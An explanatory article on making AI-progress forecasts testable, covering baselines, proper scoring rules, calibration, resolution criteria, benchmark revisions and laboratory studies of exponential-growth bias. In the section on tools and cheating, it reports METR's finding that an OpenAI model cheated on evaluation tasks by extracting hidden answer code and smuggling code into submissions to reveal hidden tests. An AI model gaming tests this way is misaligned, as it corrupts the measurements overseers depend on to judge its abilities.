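# Testable forecasts of AI progress, and the tendency to predict too little change

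## What a testable forecast is, and what it means to predict too little change

Forecasts of AI progress are claims about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, what they will cost, or how widely people will use them. Most are too vague to check, but some specify a quantity, a date and a way of settling the answer, so we can compare what people expected with what happened. In August 2021, for instance, a research group offered prize money for predictions of the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimate was 12.7%, and the actual result was 50.3%.

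This one miss proves little about how people forecast. The same forecasters expected somewhat more progress than occurred on another of the contest's tests, and anyone who makes enough predictions will get some badly wrong. To claim that people predict too little change, we need to know what a forecaster with no special insight would have predicted, in which direction forecasts miss across many questions, and how much probability the forecasters gave to outcomes like the one that occurred.

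### Questions, benchmarks and time horizons

A forecast question is about an outcome that nobody yet knows. It has a date and resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding afterwards what the outcome was. The answer may be a yes or a no, a number, or a date. A probability forecast assigns a chance to each possible answer instead of picking one. For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a single figure, such as 25%. For a numerical question, it is a distribution. Forecasters usually describe the distribution with a median, which they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and outer limits that they expect to contain the outcome, say, nine times in ten. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, hold that all forecasts should take this form because a forecast should include a measure of its own uncertainty.

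The AI forecasts that attract the most attention are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AGI has not arrived, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. (Language models drafted most of this RAND Corporation report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Forecasters' existing record covers nearer-term and narrower outcomes, mainly benchmark scores.

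A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. It stops being useful when it is saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that they no longer distinguish between systems. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020. Its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score, and many later models scored in the high 80s, within a few points of each other.

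A time horizon has no such fixed maximum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. A 50% time horizon of one hour means the system succeeds on about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The system may take five minutes or a whole day to do them. The figure covers only the kinds of task in the test.

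### The two baselines

An error of ten points may be a good result or a poor one, depending on how hard the quantity was to predict. Researchers therefore compare human judges with mechanical rules that need no judgement. The no-change forecast sets every future value equal to the latest one. The trend forecast assumes that the quantity will go on changing at its past rate. Both appear, under the names "naïve" and "drift", in the University of New Mexico's *The forecasters' toolbox*, a set of course slides. With T observations, from y₁ to y_T, the trend forecast for h periods ahead is

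y_T + h × (y_T − y₁) / (T − 1)

This amounts to drawing a straight line from the first observation to the last and extending it.

The two rules can give very different forecasts. Suppose that the best system's time horizon was 15 minutes a year ago, 30 minutes six months ago and 60 minutes today. The no-change forecast for a year from now is 60 minutes. The average rise was 22.5 minutes per half-year, so the formula gives a trend forecast of 105 minutes. But the time horizon also doubled every six months. If the same formula is applied to the logarithms of the values, which turn equal percentage changes into equal steps, it gives 240 minutes. Someone who predicts 150 minutes therefore expects the trend to speed up on the original scale but slow down on the logarithmic one, so a fair test has to fix the scale before the outcome is known.

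Another difficulty is that benchmark scores have a maximum. A straight line through the two MMLU scores above passes 100% in 2024, which is impossible. Forecasters have to predict a slowdown near the maximum, so doing so is not a sign of bias.

The no-change forecast is hard to beat in fields other than AI, where it sounds foolish. *Low-hanging fruit*, a guide to simple methods of business forecasting, cites a finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts across several businesses were no improvement on it. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes a larger test, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from about 280 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting. The average expert did slightly worse than simple algorithms that always predicted more of the same, and formal statistical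 models beat both. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that broadcasters favour the pundit who confidently predicts a coup over the cautious expert who thinks the status quo will probably continue. In politics, the cautious expert is usually the better one to listen to. However, "more of the same" can mean either the same level or the same rate of change, and these are very different predictions for a quantity that keeps doubling.

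The trend forecast is not necessarily right either. It assumes continuity, and as Sarma and colleagues note, extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The trend forecast is useful because it is explicit and takes little effort to make. If an expert's forecasts are no more accurate than it over many questions, the expert has added nothing to the past data.

### Three errors

The two baselines help separate three easily confused mistakes. Suppose the time horizon in the invented case does reach 240 minutes. A forecaster who predicted 65 minutes expected the present level to persist. Another, who predicted 120, knew about the doubling but expected it to take twice as long from now on. This is trend damping, which means predicting that a trend will continue more slowly than it has so far. In the extreme case, a forecaster who expects the trend to stop at once gives the same number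 as the no-change forecast, but for a different reason. If the horizon instead reaches only 100 minutes, the forecaster who predicted 240 made the opposite mistake and expected too much change too soon, while the one who damped the trend came close.

The difference matters for correcting the errors. Past data may be enough to weaken a belief that things will stay as they are, but they will not persuade a forecaster who already knows them and has an argument for why the trend must slow, such as a coming shortage of training data or electricity. Such arguments are sometimes right, so damping is an error only when the trend continues. If progress accelerates, even a forecaster who follows the trend exactly will have predicted too little change.

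The error of the 2021 MATH forecasters is closer to simple underestimation of how fast an unfamiliar quantity could change. They expected the score to nearly double within a year, so they did not assume that things would stay as they were. They also had little trend to damp, because the benchmark was new and had few results.

### Status quo bias in choices and in forecasts

Writers on AI often attribute low forecasts to "status quo bias". The term goes back to Samuelson and Zeckhauser's *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), which studied choices rather than predictions. The two economists gave questionnaires to 486 students in economics classes at Boston University and Harvard. One question asked students to imagine they had inherited a large sum of money and had to choose among four investments. Other students read a version in which most of the money was already in one of the four,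 and moving it would cost almost nothing. Across a range of such problems, students were more likely to choose an option when it was described as the existing arrangement. The effect was weaker when people had a strong preference and stronger when there were more alternatives. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated its size with an imagined election between two candidates who would otherwise split the vote evenly. If voters behaved like the students, the incumbent would win by 59% to 41%. They found the same pattern in real decisions about Harvard's health plans and a national retirement scheme for university teachers, by comparing new enrollees with people who had already made a choice.

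All of these people were choosing what they wanted, and no later event could prove them wrong. The evidence of bias was that groups chose differently when the same options had different labels. In forecasting, status-quo bias means a systematic tendency to predict less change than occurs, which we can detect only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Neither tendency implies the other. For example, a manager may keep an old supplier out of habit and still predict correctly that its prices will double. The causes that Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggest, including convenience, inertia and commitment to one's own past choices, also fit poorly with a stranger trying to win money by predicting a test score. The 1988 experiments are therefore not evidence that people underestimate AI, and evidence for that claim has to come from forecasting data.

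Testing a forecaster for bias requires data on many questions. If the forecaster is unbiased, each outcome is equally likely to land above or below the median forecast, so a single low forecast is weak evidence of bias. If ten questions are independent, the probability that all ten outcomes land above an unbiased forecaster's medians is 1 in 1,024, so that result would be strong evidence of bias. But questions about AI are seldom independent. One better model can raise the scores on ten benchmarks in the same month, so ten misses may amount to little more than one surprise. Selection also distorts the evidence, because people remember and retell the spectacular misses. A sound test fixes its list of questions in advance and counts the misses in both directions.

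### Scoring a probability

The direction of the misses does not show who forecast best. For that, researchers use scoring rules, which turn a probability and an outcome into a number. Suppose that an event happens, and that forecaster A had given it a 10% chance and forecaster B 25%. Both thought it unlikely, but B was less surprised. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 standing for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". A's score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and B's is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms it comes to −2.30 for A and −1.39 for B, and here higher is better. Some authors reverse the sign, so that a lower log score is the better one. Had the event not happened, A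 would have come out ahead on both rules:

| | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| B (25%) | 0.56 | 0.06 | −1.39 | −0.29 |

Both rules are what statisticians call strictly proper: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly what he or she believes, and by no other answer. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the weather forecasting of the 1950s, when Brier looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The algebra is short. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p. The expected Brier score is

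q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is zero only when p equals q, so reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe makes the expected score worse.

Some rules that look just as sensible lack this property. One takes the gap between probability and outcome without squaring it, and *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) uses it as a standard example of an improper rule. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 25% chance expects a penalty of 0.25 + 0.5p for a stated probability p. That penalty is smallest at p = 0, so the best strategy is to call the event impossible. For yes-or-no questions, the rule is equivalent to the linear score, which *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, lists as improper but still in common use. A contest that paid out on such a rule would push forecasts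 of every unlikely-looking advance towards zero, and the organisers might then mistake the effect of their own rule for a bias in the forecasters. Counting right and wrong calls has a milder defect. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), it cannot distinguish forecasts on the same side of 50%, so A and B would score the same.

The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score can never exceed 1. If a forecaster gave 1% to something that happened, the score is 0.98, and at 0.1% it is barely worse, at 0.998. The log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9 between the same two forecasts, and at 0% it is minus infinity. The choice between them matters in AI forecasting, because people have declared certain advances to be out of reach. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) also explains that, for independent events,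 the sum of the log scores ranks forecasters by the probability each gave to the whole run of outcomes.

Two proper rules can rank the same forecasters differently. If A gives 10% and B gives 25% to each of six events like the one above, and exactly one happens, A has the better average Brier score (0.143 against 0.146), but B has a slightly better average log score. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that such disagreements between imperfect forecasters' rankings can persist however much data one collects, so the rule needs to be chosen with care. Among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

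Average scores are also comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions. An average of 0.10 on easy questions may reflect less ability than 0.20 on hard ones. Weather forecasters reduce this problem with skill scores, which Gneiting and Raftery define as the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast that only matches the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A no-change or trend forecast can serve as the reference if it includes probabilities.

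### Calibration and the outcome percentile

A score combines several qualities of a forecast into one number. One of these is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Tetlock's political experts were poorly calibrated. He told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by quoting the long-run average on every question. Gneiting and Raftery therefore also consider sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecasts are. Their goal is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

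For numerical questions, outcome percentiles can help check whether forecasts predict too little change. An outcome percentile is the point in a forecaster's probability distribution at which the true value fell. If a forecaster gave a benchmark score only a 5% chance of exceeding 60%, and the score was 60%, the outcome percentile is 95. When the stated distributions are right, an outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile, and likewise for every other percentile. Over many questions, the outcome percentiles should therefore spread evenly from 0 to 100, with about a tenth of them in each tenth of the range. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) includes a histogram of these values among its tools for checking calibration.

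The shape of the histogram distinguishes kinds of error that a single miss cannot. If the percentiles bunch near 100, the forecasts were too low, and if they bunch near 0, the forecasts were too high. If they bunch at both ends, the distributions were too narrow, which means the forecasters were overconfident but not biased in either direction. For example, if nine outcomes from 20 independent questions fall in the top tenth of their forecast distributions and hardly any fall in the bottom tenth, the forecasters were predicting too little change. Well-calibrated forecasts would on average put two outcomes in each.

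When a question asks when something will happen, predicting too little change produces percentiles bunched near 0 instead, because an advance that comes sooner than expected falls early in the forecaster's distribution of dates. The same holds for any quantity that falls as the technology improves, such as an error rate or the price of a given level of performance. Anyone who pools these questions with ones about rising quantities has to reverse one set of percentiles first, or a consistent bias will cancel out.

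## How to write a prediction about AI that can be proved wrong

Every scoring rule needs an outcome, and with AI the outcome is often harder to establish than it sounds. The same model can get very different scores on the same test on the same day, and the people who run a test may correct or abandon it before the forecast is due. Good resolution criteria therefore specify in advance the quantity, any threshold, the date, the source used to judge the outcome, the test conditions, and what happens if someone changes or withdraws the measure.

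Even experienced question writers sometimes get this wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the share of Metaculus questions that are annulled, meaning cancelled without a score, at about 8%. They built a system in which language models write the questions, and estimated its annulment rate at about 4%. That estimate is based on 100 questions that an expert resolved by hand. Three of them needed annulment. In one case a US government shutdown had stopped the collection of the required figure, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish the required data.

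Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, points out that a model's benchmark score also depends on the version of the benchmark, the way the tester prompts the model, the computing budget, the judge who marks the answers and the date of the test. A forecast that mentions only a model and a benchmark leaves these other conditions unspecified.

### Quantity, threshold and date

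A testable forecast needs a quantity, such as the highest score on MATH. "AI will be good at mathematics by 2027" doesn't name one. Once the quantity is chosen, a forecaster can give either a full distribution or the probability that the score will pass some threshold. Threshold questions are easier to answer, but they give less information. If the threshold is 80% and the best score turns out to be 50%, someone who expected 49% and someone who expected 10% were both right to say "no". A writer who always sets the threshold very high will also make people who expect little change look accurate. A full distribution avoids both problems and is necessary for calculating an outcome percentile.

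A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain measurements. METR estimated that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, within a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The model passed a 120-minute threshold if the rule uses the central estimate, but not if the rule requires the whole range to lie above the threshold.

The date in a forecast can be ambiguous because developers may have a result long before they publish it. One participant in two forecasting contests declined to forecast scores on MMLU, the 57-subject knowledge test, because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. A question about what AI systems can do by a given day would have to count such a score from the day the developer obtained it, while a question about what developers have announced would count it only from the day it was made public. The second kind of question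 is much easier to resolve, but it measures progress with a varying delay.

### The source that decides

A question should name the exact place where the answer will appear. For example, Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) directed forecasters to one column of one leaderboard. Without such a direction, people in a hurry take the first number they find, and so do language models. Bosse and colleagues used language models to resolve their questions and found that one model, Gemini 3 Pro, tended to accept snippets of search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

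The choice matters most when a developer reports results for its own model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, gives a score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and calls the test saturated. The organisation that runs the test confirmed that figure but also published a much lower one.

### Tools, harness, spending and cheating

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on the same set of games was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. The first harness, the standard one, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second preserved its hidden reasoning between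 requests and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI had designed for the purpose. Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game anew after every move because the harness discarded its reasoning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize keeps its minimal harness because using the same one for every developer gives a consistent comparison between models, and because it believes a future AGI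 should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It treats a model's performance with its developer's own features as a separate question, and now publishes both kinds of score with labels.

The choice of harness can decide whether a forecast comes true. The answer to "Will any AI system score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" is yes in one harness but, judging by Astra's results, no in the standard one. Comparing scores from different harnesses also distorts trends. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison that TNW had itself published set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large rise.

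Tools cause similar trouble. In August 2023 a paper reported that GPT-4 had solved 84.3% of the MATH problems with Code Interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. The best score that met the forecasting contest's rules had been 69.6% at the end of June. A reader asked why the new result should not count, since nothing in Metaculus's question about MATH seemed to rule it out. One of the people behind the benchmark answered that its problems assumed no calculator. Many become easy if a program can try a thousand possible answers and pick the one that works, and then the test mainly measures the ability to write a short script. The people who had taken the test for comparison had no calculators either. He did not object to calculators on MMLU, because many of the exams behind it allow them.

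He had stated the restriction early in 2022, but only in a comment, and he conceded that the question itself might not include it. Two careful forecasters could therefore have had different tests in mind, one of what AI can do for a user and the other of mathematical reasoning, and their forecasts might have differed by 15 points even if they agreed about AI. A restriction on training data caused less trouble because the contest's rules included it from the start. The paper that set the 69.6% record also described a method that added about ten points, but that method clearly did not count because it used training data the rules excluded.

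A forecast question also needs a spending limit, because a developer can often raise a model's score by paying for more attempts or a longer run. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, it gives each model one attempt, $300 and 72 hours per problem. A forecast question can copy limits like these.

Cheating is a newer difficulty. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others, it packed code into its interim submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

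| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. If a forecaster had predicted in 2025 that some OpenAI model would pass 24 hours by mid-2026, the result would depend entirely on a rule that few people would have thought to write down. But METR's standard rule is public, so forecasters can name it in their questions.

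### When the measure changes

The test itself may be faulty. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs with OpenAI's support. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. A breakdown on systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected and 12 deleted problems out of the original 350.

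The correction to FrontierMath raised scores across models but left their ranking mostly unchanged, according to posts by Epoch AI in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A forecast about which developer would lead could therefore still be tested fairly well, but a forecast that some model would pass a given score could not, because a model could now pass it without having improved.

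In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The flawed checks lower scores while the exposure in training raises them, so nobody can correct an old forecast by adding or subtracting a few points.

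Even a careful revision of a test can distort a trend measured across versions. METR replaced its first suite of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1, and Costa compared the results of seven AI systems that METR had measured on both. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Seven systems is a small sample, but someone who combines results from the two versions could easily mistake the effect of the new test for a change in how fast AI is improving.

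A forecast question can allow for changes to the test or framework it relies on by fixing the version, accepting a successor, or providing for annulment. Sometimes annulment is the only option, as when OpenAI removed a risk category from its safety framework before a question about it had resolved. But annulment can distort the forecasting record. Organisers often retire a benchmark because scores have risen faster than anyone planned for. Annulling the questions about it then removes the cases in which forecasters predicted too little change, so forecasters look less biased than they were. The distortion runs the other way when organisers withdraw a test because leaked problems had inflated its scores. It is safer to write the rule before anyone knows which case will arise. The rule could be that the last score on the old version decides, or that the question resolves "yes" if the organisers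 retire the test because models have reached its maximum.

### Definitions with several conditions

Big claims such as "AI will become general" do not correspond to any one test, so question writers sometimes combine several. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, did this on Metaculus, and about 1,700 people had made forecasts by October 2025. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, bears the grander title but already contains the four conditions. A single system has to be able to:

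- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
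- learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

One of these conditions refers to the Loebner Prize, which no longer exists. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, the last contest in the traditional format took place in 2018. Each of four judges had 25 minutes per round to question one program and one person, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), was resolved as "Ambiguous". The larger question can still be resolved, because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win silver, but someone now has to organise such a test and persuade others that it is equivalent. The format also penalises knowledge. The creator of the 2018 bronze winner observed that a program that knows the exact population of Norway reveals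 itself as a program, so a capable system has to hide what it knows.

The SAT condition seemed demanding in 2020. Today it is mainly hard to verify, since outsiders can rarely check how many old exams a developer's training data contained. The video game is now an odd requirement because developers of language models have little commercial reason to train them on it. In *Is weakly general AI already possible*, a discussion from the time of GPT-4, one commenter found it amusing that a text-based system might fail on this technicality.

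*Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, February 2026) relayed a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that the game was the only test AI had yet to pass. But his evidence came from three models: GPT-4.5 for the Turing test, GPT-3 for the pronoun test and GPT-4 for the SAT. The question requires one unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem and report on its progress in the game. If anyone disputes whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

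A compound question resolves only when the last condition is met. If each of four independent conditions has an 80% chance of being met by some date, the chance that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A forecaster who is right about three and wrong about the slowest gets the date wrong. The date may also be weak evidence about general intelligence. It could come late because nobody worked on the game, or early because a developer trained one model specifically on all four tasks. With four separate questions, readers could have told which of these had happened.

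### A vote share reported as a probability

A question writer can also have people judge the outcome instead of combining tests. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments). One of the 18 questions in LEAP's first report, from November 2025, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

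Because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, the institute decided that the panel would vote on the best match. It asked respondents what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress, but the institute's report said that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A vote share is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose that an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, she expects 20% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The average share she expects is

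0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

The institute scored answers by their squared error, which rewards people for stating this average, so her best answer was 35%. If it had used absolute error instead, her best answer would have been her median, 20%. Both figures differ from her 23% chance, and nobody could work out that chance from her answer without knowing what she thought of her fellow panelists.

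Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, later said he had misunderstood it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a vote share, and the data do not show who did which.

Outside readers noticed the error within weeks. They also pointed out that the report had dropped the words "best match", which mattered because a respondent who expected less progress than in the slow scenario still had to choose one of the three. One critic thought even the slow scenario was very ambitious, while some respondents thought AI had already reached it. By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

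The institute defended the design by saying that it wanted to check its experts' accuracy later. This was reasonable, because nobody can score a bare probability of "rapid progress". It also argued that the error had no large effect on its results, since several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. That is a fair defence of the report, but not of the 23% figure. The critics suggested asking respondents for both their own probability, which shows what they believe, and a forecast of the panel's verdict, which the institute can score.

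### A worked example

The claim "AI will soon do a junior programmer's job" might mean that AI can complete the tasks, that employers would accept the results, or that companies will employ fewer juniors. Any of these could happen without the others, so each needs its own question. "Soon" also has to be replaced with a date, so in this example all three questions resolve in 2027.

The first question is about tasks: "What is the highest 50% time horizon that METR will publish for an OpenAI model by 30 November 2027?" The answer is the point estimate on METR's website, with cheating attempts counted as failures, even if METR adds a warning about the estimate's reliability. If METR replaces its task suite, figures from the new suite count, because otherwise the answer would stop changing just when the old tasks had become too easy. If METR publishes no new figure, the question is void.

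The no-change forecast is GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours, from June 2026. The trend forecasts also use METR's figure of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. A straight line through the two points reaches about 32 hours by the closing date. On a logarithmic scale, the same points imply a doubling every three and a half months and a forecast of about 340 hours. Both trend forecasts are rough because they rest on two uncertain measurements from different versions of the suite. A yes-or-no question with a threshold of 40 hours, a working week, would still separate them. A practical problem is that METR considers its present suite unreliable far below 340 hours.

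The second question is, "In October 2027, what share of 200 ordinary junior-level tasks will a publicly available AI system complete well enough for reviewers to accept the code unchanged?" Five named companies draw the tasks at random from their own lists. The system gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $50 and 24 hours, and may use any tool a junior would have. The reviewers do not know who or what wrote the code, and they also mark work by real juniors, some of which they will reject. The test and its starting values are imaginary. If trial runs had given 20% in October 2025 and 30% in October 2026, the no-change forecast would be 30% and the trend forecast 40%.

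The third quantity is the number of people aged 22 to 25 who work as software developers in the United States, averaged over April to June 2027, as first published in a named official survey. With the same quarter of 2025 set at 100, we assume that the 2026 figure was 94.

| Question | No-change forecast | Trend forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of OpenAI's best model | 11.3 hours | 32 hours (straight line) or 340 hours (logarithmic) | METR's estimates |
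| Share of tasks accepted unchanged | 30% | 40% | Invented |
| Young developers in work (2025 = 100) | 94 | 88 | Invented |

Anyone who believes the original claim can now put a probability distribution on each line, and the results can prove them wrong. If the time horizon reaches 300 hours while reviewers still accept only 30% of the code, AI has become much better at METR's tasks without becoming a usable junior developer. If acceptance rises to 80% and employment does not move, AI can do the work but has not replaced the workers, perhaps because cheaper software has increased demand for it. Employment alone would be a poor guide, because a recession could also reduce it.

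None of the three questions covers everything a junior programmer does, such as asking colleagues what they really want or learning enough to become a senior one. The easier a question is to resolve, the further it tends to be from what people care about. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and it repeated this after Astra scored 99.9%. A vague question seems closer to what people care about, but after the date has passed everyone can claim to have been right.

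Asking several questions about one claim eases this trade-off if they don't all share the same errors. Costa collected 71 quantitative findings about AI progress and traced 52 of them to a single METR programme. Three questions that all rely on METR's tasks would share any flaw in those tasks. The programmer example draws on a test laboratory, a group of employers and a government survey, so a flaw in one source would not invalidate the other two answers.

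## Laboratory experiments on how people extend a trend

Psychologists have studied how people extend a trend since at least the 1970s. Their experiments avoid most of the difficulty of resolving a question about AI, because the experimenter invents the numbers and nobody can revise the test afterwards. The experimenter can also change one feature of a series at a time to see how it affects the forecasts. The drawback is that the correct answer comes from a formula rather than from real events.

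### Underestimating exponential growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. The best-known experiment on how people extend such growth is Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), described in Teichman and Zamir's *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022). Subjects saw an index of air pollution that rose from 3 in 1970 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1974. Some predicted the index for 1979 by intuition, and others predicted the year in which it would reach 25,000 if nothing stopped it. Each value is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the index for 1979 should be about 22,000. In some versions of the task, 90% of subjects gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Subjects did no better when they predicted each of the five years in turn, or when they saw a curve instead of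 numbers.

A doubling series shows why the errors are so large. Suppose the values so far are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A forecaster who extends the series in a straight line might add the latest rise, 8, at every step, or the average rise, 3.75.

| Forecast | After 5 more steps | After 10 more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Continued doubling | 512 | 16,384 |
| Straight line, latest rise | 56 | 96 |
| Straight line, average rise | 35 | 54 |

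After five steps, the better of the two straight lines gives 11% of the true value. After ten steps, it has risen sixfold but gives only 0.6% of the true value.

Wagenaar and Sagaria thought their subjects did multiply, but by too small a factor. In their model, when a series grows by a factor of e^b per step, people extend it by a factor of αe^(βb). The parameter α measures a person's general willingness to name large numbers, and β is the share of the exponent that the person takes into account. Someone with α = 1 and β = 1 would be right. Timmers and Wagenaar reported in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) that β was about 0.20 for most subjects who saw numbers and 0.04 for those who saw graphs. With α = 1, a β of 0.20 turns five doublings into one, so the forecast for the series above is 32 instead of 512. A β of 0.04 gives 18, close to the no-change forecast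 of 16. A very low forecast therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster expected no change.

When the psychologists Christandl and Fetchenhauer asked subjects to describe their reasoning, about a third had multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods, which ignores compounding. Others did this and then added something extra, usually too little, and some guessed.

Hanjo Hamann pointed out flaws in the 1975 experiment in 2022. The rounded numbers do not follow an exact exponential curve. The ratios between neighbouring values are 2.33, 2.86, 2.75 and 2.69, so a careful subject could have seen growth slowing at the end. Air pollution also need not grow exponentially. A subject could reasonably doubt that it would rise 150-fold in five years, but the experimenters counted that doubt as an error. Teichman and Zamir accept the criticism but argue that it does not affect the many later studies.

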